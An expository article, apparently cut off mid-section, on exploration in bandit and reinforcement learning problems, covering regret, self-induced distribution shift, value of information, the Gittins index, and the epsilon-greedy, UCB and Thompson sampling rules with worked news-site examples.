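# Exploration, the value of information and self-induced distribution shift in interactive learning

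## How a learner's choices shape its data

An interactive learner is a computer program that acts, observes the result, and uses the observation to choose its next action. Recommender systems, adaptive medical trials and robots that learn by trial and error all work this way. An interactive learner's data depend on its actions, whereas in ordinary supervised learning the program fits a model to a dataset of inputs and correct answers that was collected beforehand and is unaffected by the model. The learner's influence on its data raises two problems: how to choose actions that yield useful data as well as good results, and how to draw sound conclusions from data that the learner itself selected, caused or altered.

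Thompson (1933), in *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, defended using data, "however meagre", to guide action that cannot wait for more. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, posed the classic form of the problem, in which a player has two coins of unknown bias, earns a dollar for each head, and must choose which coin to toss each time.

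### One article per visitor

Suppose a news site shows each visitor a single article and records whether the visitor clicks on it. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses a site like this as a running example. Each article is an *arm*, a term taken from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). The *reward* is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the rule the site uses to pick an article based on what it has observed so far. The rule may be random, for instance "show the favourite to nine visitors in ten and a random article to the tenth". In a bandit problem, each choice produces an immediate reward and changes nothing else, so the next visitor's tastes do not depend on what the last visitor saw.

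A news site that learns from clicks picks an article, sees whether the visitor clicks, and revises its estimate of that article's click rate before the next visitor arrives. It never finds out whether the visitor would have clicked on a different article. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) stress this missing feedback and present an algorithm of this kind, designed for the main panel of Yahoo's front page. Before each choice, their algorithm also receives a *context*, meaning facts about the visitor such as age group, location and reading habits, so it can pick different articles for different people.

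*Regret* is the reward lost by not having taken the best action from the start. If μ* is the click rate of the best article and μ(aₜ) is the rate of the article shown to visitor t, the regret after T visitors is

R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T)].

Suppose article A has a true click rate of 6% and article B a rate of 4%. The site loses an average of 0.02 clicks each time it shows B instead of A, so 1,000 showings of B add 20 to the regret. If regret keeps growing in proportion to the number of visitors, T, the site is still making the same mistake just as often. Under a good policy, regret per visitor shrinks towards zero.

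The editors do not know the true rates, but they can compute a *posterior*, the set of probabilities they assign to the possible worlds given the data so far. Suppose they initially consider 2% and 6% equally likely as A's rate, and A then gets one click in its first 50 showings. An article with a 2% rate would get that result about 37.2% of the time, and an article with a 6% rate about 14.5% of the time. The result therefore favors 2%, but by Bayes' rule there is still a probability of about 28% (14.5 divided by 14.5 + 37.2) that A's true rate is 6%.

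### Why the site has to show articles it does not favour

The simplest policy, called *greedy*, shows each article a few times and from then on shows whichever has the highest average so far. Suppose the site shows A and B 50 times each, and A gets one click (2%) while B gets three (6%). With its true rate of 6%, A would get one click or none about 19% of the time, so this result isn't unusual. The greedy site now shows B to everyone. Every visitor adds data on B, so its average drifts from 6% towards its true 4%, while A's average stays at 2% because nobody sees it. B's average will most likely never drop below 2%, so the site will keep showing B and get 2,000 fewer clicks per 100,000 visitors than it would by showing A.

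Most of the trouble with greedy policies arises because they correct overestimates but not underestimates. Suppose a site always shows the article it rates highest. If it overrates an article and shows it, new data bring the estimate down. But the site stops showing an article it underrates, so no new data arrive to correct that estimate. More traffic does not help, since all of it goes to the article rated highest.

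In some cases the lock-in is permanent. If A gets no clicks in its 50 showings and B gets at least one, B's average will always stay above A's, so the learner never shows A again. With the rates above, this happens in about 4% of starts. Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, give a starker example, with two arms that pay off with probability 0.9 and 0.1 and one initial try of each. The greedy policy misses the better arm with probability at least 0.01, because the good arm may return a 0 and the bad arm a 1. Such a run loses an average of 0.8 every round, so expected regret grows linearly.

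Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when this can happen for problems with a finite set of possible worlds. The cause is what they call a *decoy*, an alternative world in which B is the best article but has the same click rate as in the actual world. Showing B therefore can't help the site distinguish the two worlds. If a decoy exists and the site starts with one sample per article, the greedy policy has a positive, though possibly very small, probability of showing B forever. If no decoy exists, the greedy policy does fine, but so would nearly any sensible policy, because B's click rate alone would reveal that B is not the best. For example, if the site knew that the two click rates add up to 10%, a 4% rate for B would mean that A's rate is 6%.

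Deliberate exploration is not always necessary. Slivkins and colleagues find that a greedy policy can succeed when contexts are diverse enough and rewards depend on them linearly. Jedor and colleagues find in simulations that a greedy policy can beat a standard exploring algorithm when there are many arms and relatively few rounds, because it quickly settles on one of many near-best arms while the other algorithm is still exploring. These exceptions give little reason to skip exploration on a site with few articles, many visitors and no information about them.

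Exploration usually disadvantages one person to benefit others. For example, today's visitor to a site sees a worse article so that later visitors can see better ones. Li and colleagues describe one way to limit this. The site splits its traffic at random into a small "learning bucket", where the algorithm experiments, and a larger "deployment bucket", where it shows visitors the article it currently rates highest. In their tests on Yahoo's records, a simple method that sometimes shows a random article while learning achieved about 1.6 times the click rate of purely random choice in the deployment bucket when it could learn from all the learning bucket's data, and about 1.23 times with 1% of that data.

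A greedy learner can also benefit from another learner's exploration. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) proves that a greedy algorithm's regret stays below a constant when it shares data with a second algorithm that tries the best arm often enough. The same greedy algorithm might get stuck on a worse arm if it ran alone. A company that compares the two on shared data could therefore conclude that exploration is unnecessary, even though the greedy algorithm did well because of the other algorithm's exploration.

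### Actions with later effects

Bandit problems leave out how an action affects the learner's future situation. The usual model that includes this effect is the *Markov decision process*, which consists of *states* (the situations the learner can be in), *actions*, rewards, and *transitions* (the probabilities of each next state). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which rewards count. Brunskill's (2018) *Lecture 11*, slides for a course on reinforcement learning (learning to act from rewards), treats a bandit as the simple case where actions do not affect the next state.

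The best article for the news site to show first can depend on the horizon, which here is the number of articles whose clicks count. Suppose the site shows a second article to any visitor who stays. A sensational piece gets clicks from 8% of visitors, and 30% of those who see it first stay for another article. An explainer gets clicks from 5%, and 80% stay. If only the first article counts, the sensational piece is the better choice. If two articles count and the second is always the sensational piece, it is better to open with the explainer, which brings 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.114 clicks per visitor, compared with 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.104 for opening with the sensational piece.

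*On-policy* data come from the policy being trained, and *off-policy* data come from any other policy. If the site has opened with sensational pieces all year and the editors now want to train a policy that opens with explainers, the log from that year is off-policy for the new policy.

### Shifts in the data

*Distribution shift* is a change over time in the probabilities that generate the data. Here the input x is the visitor and the article, and the outcome y is click or no click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish two common kinds of shift in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. *Covariate shift* is a change in P(x), the mix of inputs, as when different people visit the site. *Concept shift* is a change in P(y|x), the outcome for a given input, as when the same people respond differently to the same article.

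Either kind of shift can happen without the learner causing it. For example, a model trained on summer data to predict car crashes will have to make predictions about snowy roads in winter. A shift is *self-induced* when the learner's own actions or predictions cause it. Krueger and colleagues call this "auto-induced distributional shift".

### Four ways a learner alters its own data

A learner can alter its data in four ways, and they need different remedies.

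The mildest effect is selection, in which the learner determines which outcomes are logged but doesn't change the visitors or their tastes. Much of this selection is desirable, since a site that has learned that article A is better should show A. It leads to errors when someone analyzes the log as if the site had chosen articles at random. For example, if the site shows its football article only to football fans and 10% of them click, 10% is not the click rate the article would get if every visitor saw it.

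In a Markov decision process, the learner's actions also affect which states it reaches. Suppose 1,000 people visit the site with two articles. If the learner shows the sensational piece first, it makes 300 second choices, and if it shows the explainer first, it makes 800, probably for a different mix of readers. Designers normally want a learner to have this influence, because reaching better states is a large part of the purpose of reinforcement learning. But it is a mistake to train a model on the states that one policy reaches and then let it act in a way that leads to other states, where it has little or no data.

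Stored data cause a separate problem, because earlier versions of the policy produced them. Suppose that last month the site showed A to 90% of visitors and B to 10%. The average click rate in the log is 5.8%. A new policy that shows A to 20% and B to 80% would get 4.4%, with the same articles and the same readers. Reusing old data is usually a good idea, since collecting new data takes time and loses clicks, but it is a mistake to treat the old log as though the current policy had produced it. Li and colleagues faced this problem when they wanted to test new algorithms on past records, which show results only for the articles that the old policy picked. They used a portion of Yahoo's traffic for which the site had picked articles at random. This gave them about 36 million events from one week in May 2009.

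Finally, deployment can change the people or the world that the learner predicts. This is the only case in which the thing under study itself changes, setting aside the learner's own movement from state to state. Krueger and colleagues give an example of covariate shift, in which a media outlet that publishes inflammatory content may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away. In their example of concept shift, exposure to a fake news story can make the story seem more accurate to the reader, and presumably more interesting.

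Such changes can look like progress. Suppose that 500 partisan readers click on political articles at a rate of 10% and 500 moderate readers at a rate of 2%. The site gets 60 clicks from 1,000 visits, or 6%. If its choice of articles drives away half of the moderates, it gets 55 clicks from 750 visits, or 7.3%. The click rate has risen by more than a fifth, even though no reader's tastes have changed and the site gets fewer clicks.

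Some of the changes a learner causes are desirable. A system that warns drivers of an imminent collision, for example, is installed to make its own predictions false. Krueger and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning typically encourages self-induced shifts as a way to raise reward, while supervised learning assumes in theory that they do not occur. They separate wanted from unwanted shifts by asking whether the change serves the designers' goal. This test seems right, but it is only as clear as the goal. A growing taste for foreign news is a success if a site's owners hope to interest readers in it, but it spoils the measurement if they wanted to predict what existing readers like.

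Choosing articles at random corrects for selection bias and makes old logs much easier to use, but it does not undo a site's influence on its readers. Yahoo decided separately for each page view whether to show a random article, so a visitor who saw one might see the usual selection after refreshing the page. Click rates from such a sample are fair estimates for the site's current readers, who include people whose tastes the site has already changed but not the people it drove away.

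## Putting a value on an observation before making it

Whether exploration is worthwhile depends on what the learner might do differently afterwards. The *value of information* is the expected gain in later decisions from an observation, without subtracting what the learner gives up to make it. The learner can calculate this value before making the observation.

*Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2017) gives a simple example with two arms. One arm pays 1 with probability 1/2, and the learner knows this. The other arm is either good, paying 1 with probability 3/4, or bad, paying 1 with probability 1/4. The paper leaves the prior probability of a good arm open, so suppose it is 0.2. The unknown arm then pays 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.35 on average, so a learner with one round left should play the known arm.

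### Perfect and sample information

Write θ for the facts the learner doesn't know and μₐ(θ) for the average reward of action a if those facts hold. The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is

EVPI = E[maxₐ μₐ(θ)] − maxₐ E[μₐ(θ)].

In the first term the learner picks the best action after finding out θ, and in the second it has to pick without knowing θ. In the example, a learner who knew the truth would play the unknown arm if it was good and the known arm otherwise, for an average of 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.55. Without that knowledge it gets 0.5, so perfect information is worth 0.05 a round. No experiment can be worth more than perfect information, so EVPI is a quick way to rule out experiments that cost too much.

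Real observations are usually noisy. If y is the result of an observation, or of several, the *expected value of sample information* (EVSI) is

EVSI = E_y[maxₐ E(μₐ(θ) | y)] − maxₐ E[μₐ(θ)].

To value an observation before making it, the learner works out its best action after each possible result and averages the expected payoffs of those actions, weighting each by the probability of the result. It then subtracts the expected payoff of the best action it could take without the observation. Raiffa and Schlaifer set out this calculation in their 1961 textbook *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*.

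One observation of the unknown arm is worth nothing, because the known arm is still the better choice whether the observation is a success or a failure. A success, which has probability 0.35, raises the probability that the arm is good from 0.2 to 0.15/0.35, or about 0.43, and raises the arm's expected reward to 0.464. A failure lowers the expected reward to 0.288. But two successes in a row, which have probability 0.1625, raise the expected reward to 0.596. The learner would then switch and gain 0.096 a round, so two observations are worth 0.1625 × 0.096 ≈ 0.0156 for each later round.

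Howard popularised the idea of perfect information as a clairvoyant whose services have a price. Howard and Matheson (1984) reprint his example of a company bidding for a contract in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. The company's cost could be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. Its best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing the cost in advance would add 1/96, and knowing the rival bid would add 27/96. Knowing both would add 29/96, which is more than the sum of the two separate values. It is therefore unsafe to value observations separately and add up the results.

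### When free information can hurt

Free information cannot lower the expected reward of an ideal Bayesian decision-maker. The best-known proof is I. J. Good's, from 1967. Let a* be the action the learner would choose without looking. Whatever result y it sees, it can still choose a*, and it will choose something else only if that has a higher expected reward given y. So for every y,

maxₐ E(μₐ(θ) | y) ≥ E(μ_{a*}(θ) | y).

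The average of the right-hand side over all possible results is the expected reward of a*. EVSI is therefore never negative, and it is positive if there is any chance of a result that would make the learner strictly prefer another action. Ramsey proved before Good that free knowledge is beneficial in expectation, in a note published long after his death, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990). Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another early version in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

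The theorem is about averages, so a particular piece of information can still do harm. In Howard's example, there is a 7/32 probability that learning the cost lowers the company's profit.

The averages also depend on the learner's prior. Suppose the learner gets two free observations and switches to the new arm if both are successes. If the arm is bad, the learner switches one time in 16 and then loses 0.25 a round, for an average loss of about 0.016 a round. If the arm is good, the average gain is about 0.14 a round. A learner who believes that one arm in five is good should therefore follow this rule. But if only one arm in twenty is good, a learner who still believes it is one in five loses about 0.008 a round on average by making the observations and following the rule.

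In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. One is that the learner will update by Bayes' rule and then act on the result. A learner that takes a single success as proof that the arm is good will switch to it after seeing one, though the arm's average reward is really 0.464. The learner then loses an average of 0.35 × 0.036 ≈ 0.0125 a round, so it would do better to refuse the free observation.

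The proof also assumes that an observation changes only the learner's beliefs. But a rival may change his bid if he discovers that the company has seen it, and a news site may change its readers' tastes while measuring them.

An observation also isn't free if making it means giving up another opportunity. Sattarifard (2024), in *To Ask or Explore*, studies a bandit learner who may ask an adviser about an arm once, at no charge, and finds that waiting to ask is sometimes better. This is consistent with Good, since a learner who asks now gives up the chance to ask a better question later.

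### Increasing returns

An observation can be worth more than the one before it, as in the example. If the learner receives a fixed number of free observations of the unknown arm and then has to choose, their total value for each later round is as follows.

| Free observations | Value per later round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0156 |
| 3 | 0.0180 |
| 4 | 0.0268 |
| Perfect information | 0.0500 |

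Evidence is useful in this problem only when it is strong enough to change the learner's choice, and a single observation isn't. The second observation adds 0.0156, the third only 0.0023, and the fourth 0.0088. The third can stop the learner from switching after two lucky successes, but it can't give a new reason to switch, because two successes and one failure leave the expected pay at 0.464, which is too low to justify switching. With four observations, three successes are enough to justify it.

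Economists have known about such increasing returns for decades. Radner and Stiglitz proved that they must occur over some range under certain conditions. Their proof requires finitely many states and signals, and *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (2002) finds sufficient conditions for increasing returns in a more general setting. It also discusses how hard it is to guarantee diminishing returns everywhere.

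Spreading observations evenly can waste them. *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* shows that when there are many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some completely. Suppose the learner has the known arm, four independent copies of the unknown arm, and four free observations. Observing each copy once is worth nothing, because one observation cannot raise a copy's estimated value above 0.464. Observing a single copy four times is worth 0.0268 a round, and observing two copies twice each is worth 0.0287, even though the other two go unobserved.

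In a bandit problem, the learner can observe an arm only by playing it, so trying an arm that looks worse means giving up expected reward. One plan is to try the unknown arm once, and again only if the first try succeeds. The first try gives up 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15. With probability 0.35 there is a second try, which gives up another 0.036. The expected loss is 0.15 + 0.35 × 0.036 ≈ 0.1625, and the expected gain is 0.0156 for every round after the two tries. The gain exceeds the loss if at least 11 rounds follow.

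### The knowledge gradient

Many practical rules look only one observation ahead. The best known is the *knowledge gradient*. Let Vₜ be the highest expected pay of any arm given the data at round t. The knowledge gradient of arm a is the expected increase in this number from playing the arm once,

vₐ = E[Vₜ₊₁ | play a] − Vₜ,

and if there are T rounds in all, the learner plays the arm with the highest value of

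(expected pay of a) + (T − t) · vₐ.

The second term is the EVSI of a single observation multiplied by the number of rounds in which the learner can use it. This rule can choose a poor arm because of what it reveals about the others, unlike rules that only try arms that might be best.

But in the example, vₐ is zero for both arms, so the known arm scores 0.5 and the unknown arm 0.35, however large T is. The learner plays the known arm, learns nothing, and faces the same comparison in the next round, so it never tries the unknown arm. Its expected regret is 0.05 a round, or 50 after 1,000 rounds. Russo and Van Roy show that this happens whenever the prior probability of a good arm is 1/4 or less. At a slightly higher prior of 0.3, a single success would raise the unknown arm's expected reward to 0.531. One observation then adds 0.0125 to the expected reward of each later round but lowers the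 current round's by 0.1, so the rule tries the arm if more than eight rounds follow.

Russo and Van Roy also use the example to show that any deterministic rule that chooses an arm from the learner's current beliefs alone, ignoring how many rounds are left, has a prior for which regret grows in proportion to time. If the rule plays the known arm at some belief, it will play that arm forever once it reaches that belief. If it plays the unknown arm at every belief, it keeps playing that arm even when it is bad. Their own method, information-directed sampling, avoids this problem by choosing at random between arms.

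The knowledge gradient does much better in some other settings. Ding (2019) proves in *Knowledge Gradient for Selection with Covariates* that a version of it is *consistent* when the best alternative depends on known characteristics, such as those of a patient. With an unlimited sampling budget, it almost surely finds the true best choice for every value of those characteristics. Earlier work proved the same for several simpler selection problems. In such problems the learner samples first and chooses afterwards, so it has no safe arm to fall back on while it learns. The usual models also assume normally distributed noise, so a sufficiently extreme result could overturn any ranking, which gives every observation of an uncertain alternative some value.

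*Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (Wang and Powell, 2016) proves a bound on how well the policy does with a limited budget, which consistency alone doesn't provide. The proof assumes that the value of information is *submodular*, which roughly means that an observation is worth less the more observations the learner already has. The paper proves submodularity for two alternatives in its setting and gives other conditions for it. The example above also has two arms, but its value of information isn't submodular, because the second observation is worth more than the first.

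One repair is to value several observations of the same arm together. Frazier and Powell's KG* rule does this, and would correctly value two observations here at 0.0156. Russo and Van Roy accept that the rule helps in cases like this one but warn that it may misjudge the value of information in more general problems, such as those where the learner has to combine results from different arms. Looking a few steps further ahead also helps. In Sattarifard's simulations of bandits with 50 rounds, approximations that plan over a shortened horizon perform nearly as well as the best possible policy.

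### The exact solution

The best possible policy takes into account how each result would change every later choice. One can compute it by *dynamic programming*, which solves the last round first and then works backwards. The trick is to treat the learner's beliefs as the state. In the example, the state is the probability p that the unknown arm is good, together with the number of rounds left, n. The arm's expected pay is m = 0.25 + 0.5p. Write p⁺ and p⁻ for the probabilities after a success and after a failure. The highest expected total reward, Vₙ(p), is the larger of two numbers:

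- play the known arm: 0.5 + Vₙ₋₁(p)
- play the unknown arm: m + m · Vₙ₋₁(p⁺) + (1 − m) · Vₙ₋₁(p⁻)

with V₀ = 0. Suppose the learner has seen one success and has two rounds left. Playing the known arm twice brings 1. Playing the unknown arm brings 0.464 now. In the last round, the learner gets 0.596 if the arm has just succeeded again, and otherwise goes back to the known arm for 0.5. The total is 0.464 + 0.464 × 0.596 + 0.536 × 0.5 ≈ 1.009. So the unknown arm is the better choice even though the known arm pays more on average.

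With the prior of 0.2, the recursion shows that the unknown arm is worth trying if there are at least 10 rounds in total. The simple plan above needs 13 rounds, two for the tries and 11 afterwards. The exact policy does better because it keeps learning after the second success and can still return to the known arm.

If there is no fixed last round, the usual approach is to *discount*, so that a reward t rounds ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now, where γ is a number below 1. Rewards more than a few multiples of 1/(1 − γ) rounds away hardly matter. The value of a belief b then satisfies the *Bellman equation*,

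v(b) = maxₐ Σ_y P(y | b, a) · [r(y) + γ · v(b′)],

where r(y) is the reward that comes with result y and b′ is the belief after action a and result y. Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, explain how to solve it by *value iteration*. One starts with any guess for v, puts it into the right-hand side to get a new guess, and repeats. Each pass multiplies the largest possible error by γ or less. With γ = 0.99, it therefore takes up to about 460 passes to make the error a hundred times smaller.

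They apply this to problems like the known-arm example, with one fair coin and one coin of uncertain bias. The best policy sometimes plays the uncertain coin even when the fair coin looks better, and its regret grows only with the logarithm of 1/(1 − γ). For the arms used here, an exact calculation shows that the learner should play the unknown arm as long as its probability of being good is above about 0.19 when γ = 0.9, or about 0.028 when γ = 0.99.

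Below the cut-off, the best policy also abandons the unknown arm permanently. With γ = 0.99 and a prior of 0.2, it does so as soon as failures outnumber successes by two, and it abandons a good arm one time in nine. Getting stuck is therefore not always a mistake, since a learner that gives less weight to distant rewards can reasonably accept some risk of missing the better arm. The knowledge gradient's fault in this example is that it never tries the unknown arm at all, even when the future is very long.

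Dynamic programming is easy here because a single number describes the learner's beliefs, but most problems are far larger. If each arm's success rate could be anything between 0 and 1, the learner has to track the successes and failures of every arm. After 100 rounds with two arms, there are 176,851 combinations of these counts, which a laptop can handle. With ten arms, there are about 5 × 10²¹. If results from one arm also bear on others, or if visitors differ, even the counts may not be enough to describe the beliefs. Russo and Van Roy say that it is generally infeasible even to store the best policy, let alone compute it. The same idea extends to problems in which actions also change the learner's situation. These can be treated as Bayes-adaptive decision processes, which are even harder to solve.

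### The Gittins index

One important class of problems lets us split the calculation into small parts. Suppose the arms are independent, the learner plays one arm at a time, and it discounts future rewards by a constant factor. Gittins showed that the learner can then give each arm a number, without looking at the other arms, and always play the arm with the highest number.

This number, the *Gittins index*, is the pay of a known arm that would make the learner indifferent between two options: playing the known arm for ever, and trying the uncertain arm with the right to fall back on the known arm at any time. In symbols, the index of an arm about which the learner has belief b is

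G(b) = max over τ of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)],

where τ is any rule for when to stop, as long as the learner plays at least once. It is the highest average reward per discounted round that the learner can get from the arm by choosing well when to stop.

The unknown arm in the example has an expected reward of 0.35. With γ = 0.8 its index is 0.444, so the learner should stay with the known arm. With γ = 0.9 the index is 0.508, just enough to justify trying the unknown arm, and with γ = 0.99 it is 0.698. The difference between the index and the expected reward is the value of being able to learn about the arm and then keep or drop it. In Gittins's published tables, an arm whose success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 has an index of 0.7029 for γ = 0.9. A learner should therefore prefer trying such an arm, whose expected reward is 0.5,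 to taking one with a guaranteed reward of 0.7.

Weber gave an intuitive proof in 1992 that this policy is optimal. In the proof, a casino charges a fee for each play of an arm, set so that a player who stops at the best time just breaks even. When an arm does so badly that the player would rather quit, the casino lowers the fee until playing is just worthwhile again, so each arm's fee never rises. Under any policy, expected rewards can't exceed expected fees. Playing the arm with the highest index breaks even, because the player never leaves an arm while it is doing better than its fee requires. This policy also pays the highest fees first, which with discounting makes their total value as large as possible. Its expected rewards are therefore as high as those of any policy.

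The proof fails if an arm can change while it is not being played, as a news story does when it gets old, because the order of play then affects the fees. It also fails if switching between arms carries a penalty. With several uncertain arms and a fixed number of rounds, the index policy is no longer optimal in general, because the value of exploring one arm depends on how many rounds go to the others.

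An index calculated separately for each arm can fail when arms carry information about one another, because it ignores that information. Hirling and colleagues study two coins, one good and one bad, where each toss gives as much information about one coin as about the other. The learner should play whichever coin looks better, because it can't learn more by choosing the other. If the coins succeed with probability 3/4 and 1/4 and each is equally likely to be the good one, the total expected regret stays close to 1 however long the horizon is.

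Hirling and colleagues note that even where the index is optimal, it can often only be approximated. A site with changing stories and many kinds of readers doesn't meet the conditions for the index to be optimal.

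## Choosing actions when each one pays at once

Exact solutions are rarely practical, so bandit learners mostly use simpler rules that keep retrying less favoured arms. The news site's unlucky start shows how these rules differ. Article A, whose true click rate is 6%, has one click from 50 showings, and article B, whose true rate is 4%, has three.

### Epsilon-greedy

*Epsilon-greedy* plays the arm with the highest average with probability 1 − ε, and a random arm with probability ε. The learner keeps a count nₐ and an average x̄ₐ for each arm. After playing arm a and receiving reward r, it updates them:

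nₐ ← nₐ + 1, then x̄ₐ ← x̄ₐ + (r − x̄ₐ)/nₐ.

With ε = 0.1, the site still shows A to 5% of visitors, so A's average climbs towards 6% and eventually overtakes B's.

The rule keeps exploring at the same rate after it has found the best arm. Suppose two arms give a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the learner plays the worse arm in at least 5% of rounds and loses 0.1 on average each time. Its expected total loss is at least 50 after 10,000 rounds and 5,000 after a million.

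The obvious remedy is to shrink ε over time. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved that regret grows only with the logarithm of time if ε in round t is the smaller of 1 and cK/(d²t), where K is the number of arms, c is a constant (a little over 5 is enough), and d is no larger than the gap between the best arm and the second best. For the two arms above, ε is about 1,000/t after the first 1,000 rounds, which the learner plays at random. It falls to about 10% by round 10,000 and 0.1% by round one million.

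But this schedule requires knowing the gap in advance. In their simulations, Auer and colleagues found no value of c that worked reasonably well on all the problems they tried, and performance fell quickly when c was badly chosen. Slivkins gives a schedule that doesn't depend on the gap, ε = (K ln t / t)^(1/3). With two actions (K = 2), ε is about 12% at round 10,000 and 3% at round one million. This schedule has a weaker guarantee, since regret may grow roughly as T^(2/3).

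### Upper confidence bounds

Random exploration is also wasteful because it tries a hopeless arm as often as a promising one. Under an upper confidence bound rule, the learner instead scores each arm by the highest mean reward that is still plausible for it, and plays the arm with the highest score. The learner then either gets a high reward, if the arm is that good, or collects data that lower the arm's score.

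UCB1, the version that Auer and colleagues analysed, plays every arm once and then always plays the arm with the highest value of

x̄ₐ + √(2 ln t / nₐ).

The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. In the news example, both articles start with a bonus of 0.43, so the site next shows B, which has the higher average. Each showing of B shrinks B's bonus, while A's grows slowly with t. If B's average stays at 6%, the site shows A again after 11 more showings of B.

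The regret bound starts from Hoeffding's inequality. For s independent rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that their average is more than c above the true mean is at most e^(−2c²s), as is the probability that it is more than c below. If c is UCB1's bonus, √(2 ln t / s), each probability is at most t⁻⁴.

Now suppose that UCB1 plays an arm whose true mean is Δ below the best. At least one of the following must be true:

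- the best arm's average is below its true mean by at least its bonus
- the worse arm's average is above its true mean by at least its bonus
- the worse arm's bonus is more than Δ/2.

Otherwise the best arm's score would be above its true mean and the worse arm's score would be below that level. Once the worse arm has had 8 ln T / Δ² plays, its bonus is at most Δ/2, so any further play requires one of the averages to be badly off. That is rare, but the proof needs some care, because the number of plays behind each average depends on earlier results. (The same dependence biases the averages.) Auer and colleagues therefore add up the failure probabilities for every possible pair of counts. There are at most t² pairs in round t, each with a probability of at most 2t⁻⁴, for a total of 2/t². Summed over all rounds, this is at most π²/3. The expected number of plays of the worse arm is therefore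 at most

8 ln T / Δ² + 1 + π²/3.

Multiplying by Δ and adding up over the worse arms gives the bound on regret.

This guarantee is loose. For the arms with means 0.6 and 0.5, it allows a regret of 737 after 10,000 rounds, although choosing between them by coin toss would give a regret of only 500. In practice, UCB1 does much better than the guarantee. If both arms' averages equalled their true means, their scores would be equal once the worse arm had been played about 880 times, for a regret of about 88.

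UCB1 does worse when rewards are rare. Its bonus is sized for the most variable rewards possible between 0 and 1, but clicks at a rate of 5% vary much less. By the same rough calculation, the news site would show the worse article to about 17,000 of its first 100,000 visitors and lose about 340 clicks. Auer and colleagues also tried a version called UCB1-Tuned, which shrinks the bonus when an arm's observed variance is low. It performed substantially better in nearly all their experiments, though they couldn't prove a regret bound for it.

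### The Lai–Robbins bound

Some regret is unavoidable. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, considered every rule whose regret, on every problem of a given kind, eventually grows more slowly than any positive power of T. They proved that such a rule must play each worse arm at least about ln T / KL times as T grows. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how fast observations of the worse arm distinguish it from an arm as good as the best. For arms that pay 1 with probability p (the worse arm) and q (the best), it is

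KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The condition excludes rules such as always playing the first arm, which has no regret if that arm is the best.

The proof compares the actual world with a second one that differs only in that the worse arm is slightly better than the other arm. A good rule must neglect this arm in no more than roughly one run in T in the second world. But after m plays of the arm, the results are typically only e^(m·KL) times as likely in the actual world as in the second. If the rule stops playing the arm before this ratio reaches about T, it will also stop too often in the second world, where the arm is best. Setting e^(m·KL) = T gives m = ln T / KL.

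For arms with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the KL divergence is 0.0204, so a good rule has to play the worse arm about 49 ln T times and lose about 4.9 ln T in expected reward. This table compares that loss with those of the other rules. The epsilon-greedy rows count only the reward lost to random plays.

| Regret for arms of 0.5 and 0.6 | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant ε = 0.1 | 50 | 5,000 |
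| Shrinking ε, gap known | 165 | 395 |
| UCB1, guarantee | 737 | 1,106 |
| UCB1, rough estimate | 88 | 249 |
| Lai–Robbins, 4.9 ln T | 45 | 68 |

Exploring at a constant rate looks acceptable over 10,000 rounds but very poor over a million, so a short trial can be misleading about long-term performance.

The bound holds only in the limit, so the figures of 45 and 68 are not strict minimums at those horizons. At T = 100, the formula gives about 23, but a learner that always played the worse arm would lose only 10. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) show in *Explore First, Exploit Next* that regret grows almost linearly at first, while the learner has too little data to tell the arms apart. It becomes logarithmic only at the end. In their example with six arms that pay off between 0.5% and 5% of the time, a good algorithm's regret stays below the "lower bound" unless T is extremely large. They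 warn that many applications may never reach the logarithmic phase.

The bound also depends on the gaps between arms. If the gaps can depend on the horizon, every rule has regret of at least √(KT)/20 on some problem, provided T is at least K. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that UCB's worst-case regret grows as √T, ignoring logarithms, while epsilon-greedy's grows as T^(2/3). It also notes that KL-UCB, a refinement that builds its confidence bounds from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, attains the Lai–Robbins constant.

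### Thompson sampling

Another rule, from Thompson's 1933 paper, plays each arm with the probability that it is the best one. The learner draws one possible world from its posterior and plays the arm that is best in that world, so it doesn't have to calculate those probabilities.

For rewards of 0 or 1, the usual starting assumption is that every success rate is equally likely. After Sₐ successes and Fₐ failures, the posterior for arm a is a Beta distribution with parameters Sₐ + 1 and Fₐ + 1. In each round, the learner

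1. draws a random success rate for each arm from that arm's Beta distribution,
2. plays the arm with the highest draw,
3. adds 1 to that arm's Sₐ or Fₐ, depending on the result.

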